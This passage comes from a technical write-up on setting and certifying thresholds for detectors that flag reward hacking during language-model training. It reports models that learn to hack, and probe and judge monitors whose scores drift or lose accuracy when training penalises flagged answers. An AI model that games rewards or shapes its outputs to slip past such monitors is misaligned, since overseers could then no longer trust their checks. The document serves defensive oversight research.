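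In the invented gate, with A = 1 and B = 4, the best verdict costs an average of 0.41 in the middle zone, 0.29 in the top zone and 0.013 in the bottom zone. The zones should enter the band in that order:

| Zones sent to the fallback | Coverage | Average cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.037 |
| Middle | 95.1% | 0.018 |
| Middle and top | 93.4% | 0.013 |

The last row shows a drawback of risk targets when the undesired behaviour is rare. If the developer permitted an average cost of 0.015, the gate would have to abstain on more than half of the top zone, where most of the hacks are. The target includes only the harm from verdicts and leaves out the fallback's effect on those answers. Counting all errors equally is worse, because a gate that never intervened would meet a permitted error rate of 2% at full coverage.

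The equivalence also assumes a fixed cost of abstaining, so it does not directly cover a fallback with separate values of b and L. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) let the cost vary between examples.

Many developers set a false-positive rate instead, as Wong and colleagues did when they placed their standard thresholds at 5%. This also implies a ratio between the harm of a missed hack and the harm of a wrong intervention. In the invented gate, lowering a single threshold to reach 5% is worthwhile only if a missed hack is at least 8.8 times as harmful as a wrong intervention, because the extra interventions hit 8.8 clean answers for each hack. The same 5% would imply a higher ratio if hacks were rarer, so a fixed false-positive rate doesn't correspond to a fixed judgement about harm.

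### How good the scores have to be

The cost formulas need calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

If the scores aren't calibrated but answers with higher scores are always more likely to be hacks, the best band is still a single range of scores, and the developer only has to find its two ends. Tortorella's method finds them from labelled examples. It counts the true cases and false alarms that each lower cutoff would add, and compares that trade-off with the ratio of costs. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects the method with a generalisation of Chow's rule. In the diabetes test with the highest error costs, the formulas above give thresholds of 0.09 and 0.75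 on calibrated probabilities, while the method chose 0.10 and 0.90 on raw scores. Part of the difference may come from the small dataset, which offered only eight cutoffs.

Calibration can help a developer find the right cutoffs, but it doesn't make a detector better at separating hacks from honest work. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that if recalibration preserves the order of the confidence scores, the classifier accepts exactly the same examples as before at any given coverage. In their tests on images, a standard recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate but left the trade-off between accuracy and coverage largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the trade-off because it changed the order. They measured plain error rates and left unequal error costs to future work.

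Their comparison with a perfect ordering shows how much the invented gate could gain. A perfect ordering would abstain only on the 1.3% of answers that the upper cut alone gets wrong, and would make no errors on the rest. The invented gate abstains on 4.9% and still makes errors on the remaining answers.

Coarse scores can also keep an intervention from ever triggering. In one version of the robot gate in *CATWAY*, a language model classified each instruction ten times, and the share of votes for an answer served as its confidence. The votes were often unanimous, and calibration gives all unanimous votes for the same answer the same probability. If that probability is below the threshold for acting, the gate never acts on them. For two of the six model configurations, this version never executed a clear instruction. Its average loss on an outside benchmark was 0.49 per instruction, compared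 with 0.13 and 0.09 for a version that also used graded scores. A judge that gives most hacks a rating of 10 could fail in the same way. If only 65% of the answers rated 10 are hacks, an upper threshold of 0.70 would switch the intervention off.

Stating the costs of error in a judge's instructions is not a dependable substitute for setting the thresholds from those costs. *CATWAY* cites experiments in which stated penalties either had little effect on when language models abstained, or shifted their behavior in the right direction but left it far from the best rule.

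Developers can also avoid estimating probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that a gate only has to determine which side of each threshold an example is on. It can therefore use two ordinary classifiers, trained with different weights on false positives and misses, and abstain when they disagree. For thresholds of 0.70 and 0.075, the first classifier's training would weight a false positive about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as heavily as a miss. The second's would weight a miss about 12 times as heavily as a false positive.

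Mao and colleagues train a separate model to decide when to abstain. In one of their examples, labels are random on one side of a line and predictable on the other. A simple abstention model can learn that line, but equally simple scoring functions with abstention as an extra class cannot reproduce the right rule. The separate model can be trained after the classifier is finished, which would suit a developer with an existing detector. In a training gate, it might learn that the detector is unreliable on a certain kind of problem even when the detector's scores there are extreme.

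### Where training breaks the calculation

Cost-based thresholds can work well when their assumptions roughly hold. On household instructions, the robot gate in *CATWAY* had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler approaches, one of which stated the error costs in the prompt. The gate needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. In two new settings with the same thresholds, its loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. But the set of instructions was fixed, and a mistake on one instruction had no effect on the next.

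Training violates both conditions. The formulas add up the harm from separate examples, as if the thousandth missed hack did as much harm as the first. But after fine-tuning on data with about 1% hacks, one of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked on almost every puzzle, so twice as many hacks could hardly have made the result worse. The harm from wrong interventions doesn't simply add up either, since losing the last honest answers in a style does more harm than losing the first.

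Penalties can also have a tipping point. The break-even condition from the section on penalties required recall minus the false-positive rate to exceed 0.65 at a penalty weight of 1. Raising recall from 60% to 64% in the invented gate would catch 80 more hacks, a benefit of 320 in the cost formula, but hacking would still earn more reward than honest work. A slightly larger improvement could reverse that and change the outcome of the whole run, so no fixed value of B describes both cases.

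Additivity holds better within a single training step. Ward and colleagues explain that in GRAFT, answers affect one another only through the group's average and standard deviation. Once the training program has computed the advantages, each answer contributes separately to the update. But two answers that contribute equally to an update may harm the finished model by different amounts.

The formulas remain useful if total harm changes smoothly with the number of errors, but they fail near a tipping point. In the smooth case, A, B and F are the harm from one more error of each kind at the current thresholds, and the developer has to estimate them again after a large change.

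The assumption that examples don't react to the rule also fails. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a probe flagged, the model's activations shifted once hacking was common, and the probe gave lower scores to the same text. A score that had corresponded to a 70% chance of a hack then corresponded to a different chance. If a penalty applies only above the upper threshold, training can also fill the band with hacks. The costs that justified the fallback assumed a different mixture of answers.

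The calculation holds better for some interventions than for others. It is easiest to defend for filtering a fixed dataset, because the examples cannot change in response to the thresholds, although their harms may still not be additive. With routing, the model gains little by moving its hacks between zones, and the weak point is L, because absorption in reinforcement learning remains uncertain.

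For penalties, the break-even condition is a better starting point than costs per example. A developer can then train with several pairs of thresholds and compare how often the finished models hack and how well they do the task. This takes a lot of compute because each pair of thresholds needs several long runs. Hacking can emerge early or late in a run, as Wong and colleagues found, and it differs between random seeds.

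## Testing a threshold with few labelled examples

The cost calculations treat the detector's error rates as known. In practice, a developer estimates them from a sample of labelled answers, often the same sample used to choose the threshold. A threshold that does well on that sample can do much worse on new answers, and the sample usually contains very few hacks.

### Why a good validation result can mislead

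If a threshold's true error rate is exactly at the developer's limit, its error rate in a sample will fall below the limit about half the time. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that meets the limit therefore has many chances to pick one that met it only by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026) measured this effect on simulated detectors in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. They used 200 labelled examples to find the most permissive threshold with at most 5% errors among the examples it accepted, then checked it on 5,000 new ones. The error rate on the new examples was above 5% in 49–73% of trials, depending on how common the undesired cases were.

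Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found the same problem with language-model judges. Their target was for a judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the pairs of summaries it gave a verdict on. With a threshold that just met this target on 500 labelled pairs, GPT-4 met it on new pairs in only 47.5% of runs. A cascade of cheaper and stronger judges, with thresholds chosen by a statistical test, met it in 90.8% of runs, in line with the test's 90% guarantee. The cascade gave a verdict on almost as many pairs as GPT-4 did, 55.7% compared with 57.7%.

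A few labels can still improve a threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures, and ten labelled items closed most of the gap between a default threshold and the best one. But the fitted threshold failed on four benchmarks, each with only 7–27 examples of the rarer class. Showing that a threshold's error rate is low takes many more labels than finding a useful threshold.

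### Sample sizes when nothing goes wrong

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n clean examples produce no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. Drug-safety analysts use this approximation, called the rule of three, to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

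Certifying a false-positive rate of 5% takes 59 clean examples without an error, 1% takes 299, and 0.5% takes 598. With one false positive, certifying 0.5% takes about 950 examples, and with two it takes about 1,260.

The upper threshold of the invented gate has a true false-positive rate of 0.5%. To certify it at a limit of 0.5%, a developer would need it to get through 598 clean examples without an error, which would happen only 5% of the time. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 55% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, the developer has to choose a limit well above the detector's likely true rate.

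The number of labelled examples needed also depends on the choice of bound. The figures above come from the exact binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and works for any bounded loss, but it is much looser when errors are rare. Zhou and Wang calculate that certifying a 5% error rate after searching 200 candidate thresholds takes 149 error-free examples with the exact bound and 1,520 with Hoeffding's.

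### The guaranteed-risk procedure

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, combined an exact bound with a correction for the search for a threshold. Their procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence score for each prediction, a target error rate, a permitted probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

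1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the examples at or above the threshold and the errors among them.
3. Find the error rate at which so few errors would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This is the upper bound.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it.
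5. Repeat steps 2–4, halving the range each time, for k rounds in all. Then report the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k corrects for computing k bounds in the search. Each bound has a probability of at most δ/k of being too low, so the probability that any of them is too low is at most δ. Halving the range each round keeps k small, and 5,000 labels take only 13 rounds.

The guarantee applies to the reported bound, which can miss the target if the confidence scores rank the examples badly. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

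On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier had an error rate of about 6.5% without abstaining. With roughly 5,000 labels, a target error rate of 1% and δ of 0.001, the procedure gave an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate among images the classifier did not abstain on. On separate test images, the classifier classified 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

A developer should apply the procedure to each threshold of a training gate separately, because a single error rate across all verdicts could hide a high rate of wrong interventions in the top zone.

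### Guarantees with high probability and on average

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalises this approach. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The developer calculates how likely results at least as good as those observed would be if the hypothesis were true (the p-value), then keeps the thresholds with low enough p-values after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold kept has an error rate within the limit, so the developer can choose freely among them, even by their performance on the same data. This method also assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws from one distribution.

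The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division by testing the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

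Learn-then-Test can also certify two thresholds together. The developer tests each pair of thresholds against two limits, one on wrong interventions and one on missed cases, and uses the larger of the two p-values.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee with fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious threshold for which

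n/(n + 1) × average loss on the labelled data + B/(n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of labelled examples and B is the largest possible loss. For false positives, n counts only clean examples and the condition becomes (false positives + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit. The expected loss on the next example is then within the limit, averaged over all the labelled samples the developer might have drawn. The labelled examples and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

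When a guarantee holds only on average, the error rate can still exceed the limit for an unlucky sample. When the researchers used the method to limit the share of polyp pixels missed in gut images to 10%, the average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The rate must have exceeded 10% in many splits. A developer who plans one expensive training run has reason to prefer the high-probability guarantee.

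The loss must also never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. False positives meet this condition, because raising the upper threshold can only reduce them. But the share of flagged answers that are clean can increase, because raising the threshold also removes hacks from the flagged group. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the selection procedure is stable enough.

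### Calibrating the upper threshold

Suppose the developer of the invented gate wants to flag at most 1% of clean answers and accepts a 5% risk that the chosen threshold exceeds this limit. Before seeing any labels, they choose four candidate thresholds on the detector's raw scale and decide to test them from strictest to most permissive. People then label 2,000 answers drawn at random from the 100,000, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes each. The sample contains 1,960 clean answers and 40 hacks.

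| Threshold | Clean answers flagged | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.26% | 0.54% |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.51% | 0.86% |
| 0.80 | 17 | 0.87% | 1.30% |

The first three bounds are below 1% but the fourth is not, so the developer sets the upper threshold at 0.85, which was also the hypothetical gate's original value.

Under other rules, the developer would have chosen a different threshold. The observed rates alone would have led to 0.80, as would conformal risk control, because 18/1,961 is 0.92%, which is below 1%. Bonferroni's correction would have allowed only 0.90. If the true rate at 0.85 were 1%, the probability of ten or fewer false positives would be about 1.3%, just above the 1.25% that this correction permits for each of four tests.

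The 0.85 threshold passes if the sample contains at most 12 false positives. With a true rate of 0.5%, this happens about 81% of the time. Otherwise, the developer would have to use a stricter threshold or label a new sample.

A certified false-positive rate is less informative about precision. If the true rate were 0.86%, the gate would flag about 840 clean answers along with 1,200 hacks, for a precision of 59% instead of 71%. The random sample contains only about 34 answers from the top zone, too few to measure precision well. Labelling 200 more answers from that zone would help. If 58 were clean, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 35% of flagged answers are clean.

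Clean examples may also be available without labelling. Wong and colleagues point out that they could have set thresholds from the false-positive rate in the first 15–20 steps of training. Few answers are hacks at that stage, so the share the detector flags is close to the false-positive rate. Twenty steps give 5,120 answers, but from only 320 prompts. If false positives cluster on certain prompts, the answers are not independent and a binomial bound will be too tight.

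### Why the lower threshold is harder to certify

The main risk at the upper threshold is wrong interventions, which can be measured using clean answers, and those are plentiful. Missed hacks, the main risk at the lower threshold, are harder to measure because only about 0.3% of the answers below it are hacks, so 1,000 labelled answers from that zone would include about three.

With three hacks in 1,000 labelled answers, the 95% upper bound on the share of hacks in the bottom zone is 0.77%. At that bound, the zone would contain about 720 hacks, compared with the actual 300. The developer would need about 5,000 labels to have a slightly better than even chance of certifying that at most 0.5% of the zone's answers are hacks.

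The random sample of 2,000 answers is also inconclusive. It contains 40 hacks, about six of which would fall below the lower threshold. That is a miss rate of 15%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 27%.

Cost-based thresholds depend on the answers right at the threshold, not on the zone's average, so the developer would need many labels from a narrow range of scores.

Labelling errors also matter more here. If reviewers mistake 1% of clean answers for hacks, 1,000 labels from the bottom zone will contain about ten false hacks and three real ones.

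Calibrating a threshold on clean examples alone works when labelled positives are scarce, but it leaves the miss rate unknown. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold set this way and notes that controlling false positives does not limit how many unsafe cases are missed.

A developer can collect more hacks by provoking them or by taking them from earlier runs. For one of their probes, Wong and colleagues used answers from three earlier runs that had ended in hacking. But recall measured on collected hacks applies to new hacks only if the new ones are of the same kinds in similar proportions. Developers are also least likely to have found the hacks that a detector scores lowest.

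### Buying expert labels for a fixed dataset

If the fallback is expert review, the developer can instead limit the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) keep an AI model's label when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and send the other examples to an expert. They compute the threshold so that, with a probability the user chooses, the share of wrong labels stays within a limit the user also chooses.

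The expert first labels a random sample. For each possible threshold, the method uses this sample to calculate an upper bound on the errors that would remain in the whole dataset if the AI labelled everything up to that level of uncertainty. It then sets the threshold at the lowest uncertainty where the bound exceeds the limit, and the expert labels everything at or above it.

The search needs no correction for testing many thresholds. Raising the threshold can only add errors, so the result can break the limit only if the bound is too low at the first threshold where the true error exceeds the limit. The dataset is fixed and the only randomness is in which examples the expert samples, so the examples don't have to come from any particular distribution.

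The researchers tested the method with a limit of 5% wrong labels and a confidence level of 95%. GPT-4o labelled the texts and an image classifier labelled the photographs.

| Task | Error with AI labels alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% |

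A fixed cutoff was less dependable. On the global warming dataset, accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% saved 62.5% of the expert labels but left 10.1% of the dataset mislabelled. Better uncertainty estimates and a second model increased the savings. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each news article raised the share of expert labels saved from about 14% to 42%.

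A 5% error limit would be useless for the invented gate. Only 2% of answers are hacks, so calling every answer clean would meet it. A useful limit would have to be well below 2%. The method accepts other measures of error, so a developer could count a missed hack as several ordinary mistakes.

### Which guarantees lapse when training changes the data

Some guarantees fail when the share of hacks changes. Suppose it rises from 2% to 10% in the invented gate, while the scores of hacks and clean answers keep the same distributions. The false-positive rate and recall don't change, and precision in the top zone rises from 71% to 93%. But the share of hacks in the bottom zone rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, which invalidates any certificate for that zone.

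If the answers themselves change, the bounds on false positives and recall also no longer hold. The error can be large even before training begins. Wong and colleagues used data from other tasks to set probe thresholds for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the actual rates on coding answers were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. More labels from those other tasks would not have corrected this.

Zhou and Wang tested certified thresholds on groups of examples that were missing from the calibration data. The thresholds were certified to exceed their limits at most 10% of the time, but did so in 9–30% of simulated trials, compared with at most 1% when every group appeared in both the calibration and test data. In a test on AI-generated images with a 20% limit, the threshold never failed when at most one of the three hardest image generators was missing from the calibration data, and always failed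 when all three were. Using the strictest threshold needed for any calibration group prevented most failures in the simulation, but at a 10% limit it cut the share of accepted examples from 62% to 2%.

Learn-then-Test, conformal risk control and the guaranteed-risk procedure lose their guarantees under such changes. The guarantee from Candès and colleagues still holds for the dataset they labelled, but doesn't cover answers the model produces later. In reinforcement learning, penalties favour hacks that the detector scores low, and these may have been too rare to appear in the calibration sample.

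## Keeping thresholds valid while the model changes

Drift during training can introduce new kinds of answers, change the share of answers that are hacks, or alter what a given detector score means. Each of these changes needs a different fix, and the fix for one can make another worse.

### Three kinds of drift

New kinds of answer are the hardest to handle, because moving a threshold doesn't help if the new hacks get scores similar to those of honest work. The developer has to label examples of the new behaviour and retrain the detector. Switching to another detector may not be enough. Wong and colleagues trained a model against the Qwen3 235B judge in three runs. By the end, that judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training had fallen by 30–34%.

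A change in the share of hacks is easier to deal with. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines prior probability shift as a change in how common each class is while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In a training gate, this means hacks become more or less common but look and score as they did before.

A change in what a score means mainly affects probes. A judge reads text, so an unchanged judge should rate the same text the same way throughout a run. A probe reads the activations of the model in training, which can change even if the text doesn't. Wong and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. In runs with the standard probe penalty, the scores fell by 0.24 on average. After a drop of that size, an answer that scored 0.60 at the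 start would score about 0.36, below the coding runs' threshold of 0.48.

More than one kind can occur in the same run. In the coding runs, the share of hacks rose before the activations shifted.

### Correcting for a changed share

If only the share has changed, the developer can correct calibrated scores with arithmetic. A change in the share of hacks multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), for every answer by the same factor:

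factor = [new share / (1 − new share)] / [old share / (1 − old share)]

Suppose hacks rise from 2% of answers to 30%. The overall odds of a hack then grow by a factor of (0.30/0.70) / (0.02/0.98) = 21. An answer with a score of 0.10 used to have odds of 1/9, or 0.11, of being a hack. Multiplying by 21 raises its odds to 2.33, a probability of 70%.

That equals the upper threshold of 0.70 from the section on costs. Counting answers in the invented gate confirms this. Its middle zone contains 25% of the hacks and 4.5% of the clean answers, so out of 100,000 answers it would now hold 7,500 hacks and 3,150 clean answers. About 70% of the zone would be hacks, compared with 10% before.

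Errors are as harmful as before, so the gate should still intervene above a probability of 0.70 and treat answers below 0.075 as clean. The table shows which of the detector's original scores now correspond to those probabilities.

| Share of hacks | Odds multiply by | An old score of 0.10 now means | Upper threshold on the old scale | Lower threshold on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 2.7% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
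| 2% | 1 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 30% | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The developer also has to know the new share. If the detector's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, the share of answers it flags is enough to work this out:

share of hacks = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a single threshold at the lower cut, the invented gate has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it starts flagging 29% of answers, the share of hacks is (0.29 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 30%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that uses the full range of scores. The procedure corrects every score using the current estimate of the share, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Label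 Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that this procedure needs a fully calibrated classifier to reach the true share.

Both methods give wrong answers if the detector has started to score hacks or honest answers differently. Suppose hacks stay at 2% but the false-positive rate doubles to 10%. The gate then flags 11.5% of answers, and the formula gives 8% as the share of hacks. A developer who trusted that figure would lower the thresholds and flag even more honest work.

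### When scores change their meaning

Thresholds can fail to carry over even before training starts, as the previous section noted. Wong and colleagues used a probe whose thresholds came from data about deception and flattery. The table also shows that probe's recall on coding answers.

| Intended false-positive rate | Threshold | Actual false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.8% | 13% |
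| 5% | 0.48 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 39.7% | 88% |

The actual rate was slightly below the target at the strictest threshold and four times the target at the loosest, so no single correction factor would have corrected all three thresholds. Recall minus the false-positive rate was 0.12, 0.41 and 0.48. If the penalty is as large as the reward for a correct solution, this difference must reach 0.65 for honest work to earn more reward, and all three values fall short.

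Small shifts in scores matter most when many scores lie close to the threshold. Lowering the medical probe's threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 raised its recall from 18% to 75% and its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. A drift of 0.05 in the scores could have a similarly large effect.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later version while keeping the prompts, probes and thresholds the same. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest increase from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison the rate fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

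The AUC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts. It never changed by more than 0.006 in these comparisons, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong. In most of the cases examined, a change in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate.

How much the false-positive rate drifts depends on the kind of training. In two open models, the four post-training steps after supervised fine-tuning changed the rate by at most 22%. None of those steps trained the model against the probe, so the drift is probably larger in a run that penalises flagged answers.

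If the detector still ranks answers correctly after the model changes, resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. This brought the average false-positive rate to 0.96–1.02 times the target with no new labels. A developer could do the same during a training run with stored answers known to be clean, since their labels stay correct however the model's activations change. Re-scoring stored hacks as well would show whether recall has dropped. The method can't help with a judge, because its ratings of stored text don't change with the model, and it becomes less reliable if the model's honest answers stop resembling the stored ones.

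The stored answers also have to be clean. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the reference prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts are enough to raise it above the scores of most others. A developer who collects "clean" answers from the current run without checking them could cause the same failure by accident.

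Sometimes the detector's ranking of examples degrades too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for harmful requests, personal data and other properties on two language models. Fine-tuning reduced the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, while storing the weights at lower precision did so in only about 2%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests the information was still present but had moved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes decayed faster in models that were still training, falling close to chance after 1,500 further steps.

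Duan's preferred repair uses unlabelled text to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried realignment with one common fitting method, the false-positive rate remained far from its target in every case. A developer who realigns or retrains a probe therefore has to set its thresholds again.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a frozen probe with one that continues learning after each model update and one refit from scratch. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour continues. Wong and colleagues note in earlier work that the probe can instead run on a frozen copy of the original model, so that its scores keep their meaning for any given text. This requires processing each answer a second time, and the model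 can still find hacks that the probe misreads.

### Fixed scores and fixed shares

The simplest rule is to keep the threshold at a fixed score. An alternative is to flag a fixed share of answers, those with the highest scores. The table compares the two rules for the invented gate's top zone, which originally held 1.69% of answers. The comparison assumes that the score distribution for hacks and the one for clean answers don't change.

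| Share of hacks | Fixed score: hacks caught | Fixed score: clean answers hit | Fixed share: hacks caught | Fixed share: clean answers hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 490 | 1,200 | 490 |
| 30% | 18,000 | 350 | at most 1,690 | almost none |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1,690 |

A gate that flags a fixed share of answers catches at most 5.6% of hacks when hacking surges. At that recall, a penalty would need a weight of nearly 12 to deter hacking. If hacking stops, the gate still flags 1,690 answers, all of them honest.

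Flagging a fixed share of answers works better than flagging every answer above a fixed score if training raises all scores by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, so the fixed share flags the same answers as before, while the fixed score flags many more honest ones. A developer can't choose between the rules from the number of flags alone, because a sharp increase in hacking and an upward shift in scores both raise the number of answers above a fixed score.

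### Moving thresholds in semi-supervised learning

A similar problem arises in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The classifier guesses a label for each unlabelled example and trains on the guess if its confidence exceeds a threshold. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen et al., 2022) analyses a version with two classes. Examples that score above the threshold τ get one label, and examples that score below 1 − τ get the other. Training ignores the examples in between, so the range from 1 − τ to τ is an abstention band whose fallback rule is to drop the example.

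FixMatch, a method from 2020, keeps the confidence threshold at 0.95 throughout. Early in training the classifier is rarely that confident, so most of the unlabelled data goes unused. *FlexMatch* (2021) gives each class its own threshold according to how well the classifier has learned it, but still derives these from a preset value. FreeMatch replaces the preset value with a running average of the classifier's confidence:

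new threshold = λ × old threshold + (1 − λ) × average confidence in the current batch

It then adjusts the result for each class. The constant λ controls how slowly the threshold moves. When λ is 0.99, the threshold takes 69 steps to move halfway to its new value after a sudden change.

This rule works because rising confidence usually means the classifier has improved. In a training gate, a rising average score may just mean that hacks have become more common. If hacks score 0.8 on average and clean answers 0.1, the overall average rises from 0.11 to 0.31 as hacks go from 2% to 30% of answers. A threshold that followed the average would rise by 0.2, while the odds correction would lower it substantially.

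*CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) found that such rules can also fail in their original setting. It studied models that label every pixel of an image. With an older network, 53% of pixels had a confidence above 0.95. With a modern one, 98% did, which left little variation for the threshold rule to use. An adaptive cutoff stayed near 0.3 and let almost every guess into training, including the wrong ones. Even with a safeguard to stop it falling so low, the adaptive rule scored 82.3 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 87.4 for a fixed threshold of 0.95.

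Tarubinga's solution is to check the confident guesses against labelled data that the model has not trained on. The method uses the strict threshold if at least 95% of them are correct, and the adaptive one otherwise. This chose the better rule for all six networks tested, although the adaptive rule was better for only one of them, and that result came from a single training run. The separate data mattered because, on one dataset, the confident guesses were 98.4% correct on examples used in training but only 89.3% correct on the others. A developer who retrains a detector during a run should likewise set its thresholds on answers left out of that retraining.

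*ThreshGuide* (2026) sets each class's threshold from its accuracy on labelled data and smooths the changes over time. It keeps a class's previous threshold when a labelled batch contains no examples of that class. The same precaution would suit a gate for rare hacks, because if 2% of answers are hacks, a random batch of 50 labels contains none 36% of the time.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Fresh labels let a developer recalibrate as in the previous section, but the new guarantee starts to become outdated as soon as training resumes. Adaptive conformal inference instead makes a small correction after every label.

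Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed the method for prediction sets, which are ranges of values meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. It carries over to the upper threshold of a gate. Let α be the target false-positive rate and α(t) the working rate at step t. The developer sets the threshold so that a share α(t) of recent clean answers score above it. When someone labels the next clean answer, err(t) is 1 if the gate flagged it and 0 if not, and the working rate changes:

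α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Each false positive makes the gate stricter about flagging, and each clean answer it leaves alone makes it slightly less strict. The step size γ determines how fast the gate adjusts. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, one false positive lowers the working rate by about half a percentage point, which takes 99 correct decisions to undo.

After T labelled clean answers, the average error rate differs from α by at most

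(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (T × γ)

This holds for any sequence of data, even if the model changes in response to the gate. On stock-market data, the adaptive method stayed close to its target, while the fixed method drifted far from it during the 2008 crisis.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. With the figures above and a starting rate of 1%, the bound after 2,000 labelled clean answers is about 10 percentage points, which is useless for a 1% target. Reducing it to half a point takes about 40,000 labels. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound after 2,000 labels to about one point, but then a single false positive pushes the working rate below zero. The gate would not flag anything, including hacks, until people had labelled about 80 more clean answers. The guarantee on the average would still hold, because it allows periods of no intervention to cancel out periods of too much. *Conformal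 Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that adapts to the size of the shift, so the user doesn't have to know it beforehand.

The larger obstacle is getting labels. A stock price is known the next day, but someone has to check whether an answer was a hack. Controlling missed hacks in the same way would require a steady supply of labelled hacks, which are scarce until the problem is serious.

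*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to labels that arrive only some of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) obtains labels only through separate requests. Over T rounds, it requests labels in an expected fraction T^(−1/3) of them, and its shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate. For 100,000 answers, that is about 2,150 labels and, before allowing for a constant factor, a shortfall of around 2 percentage points. That shortfall may be too large for a gate with a 1% limit.

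### Labels and data that depend on the gate

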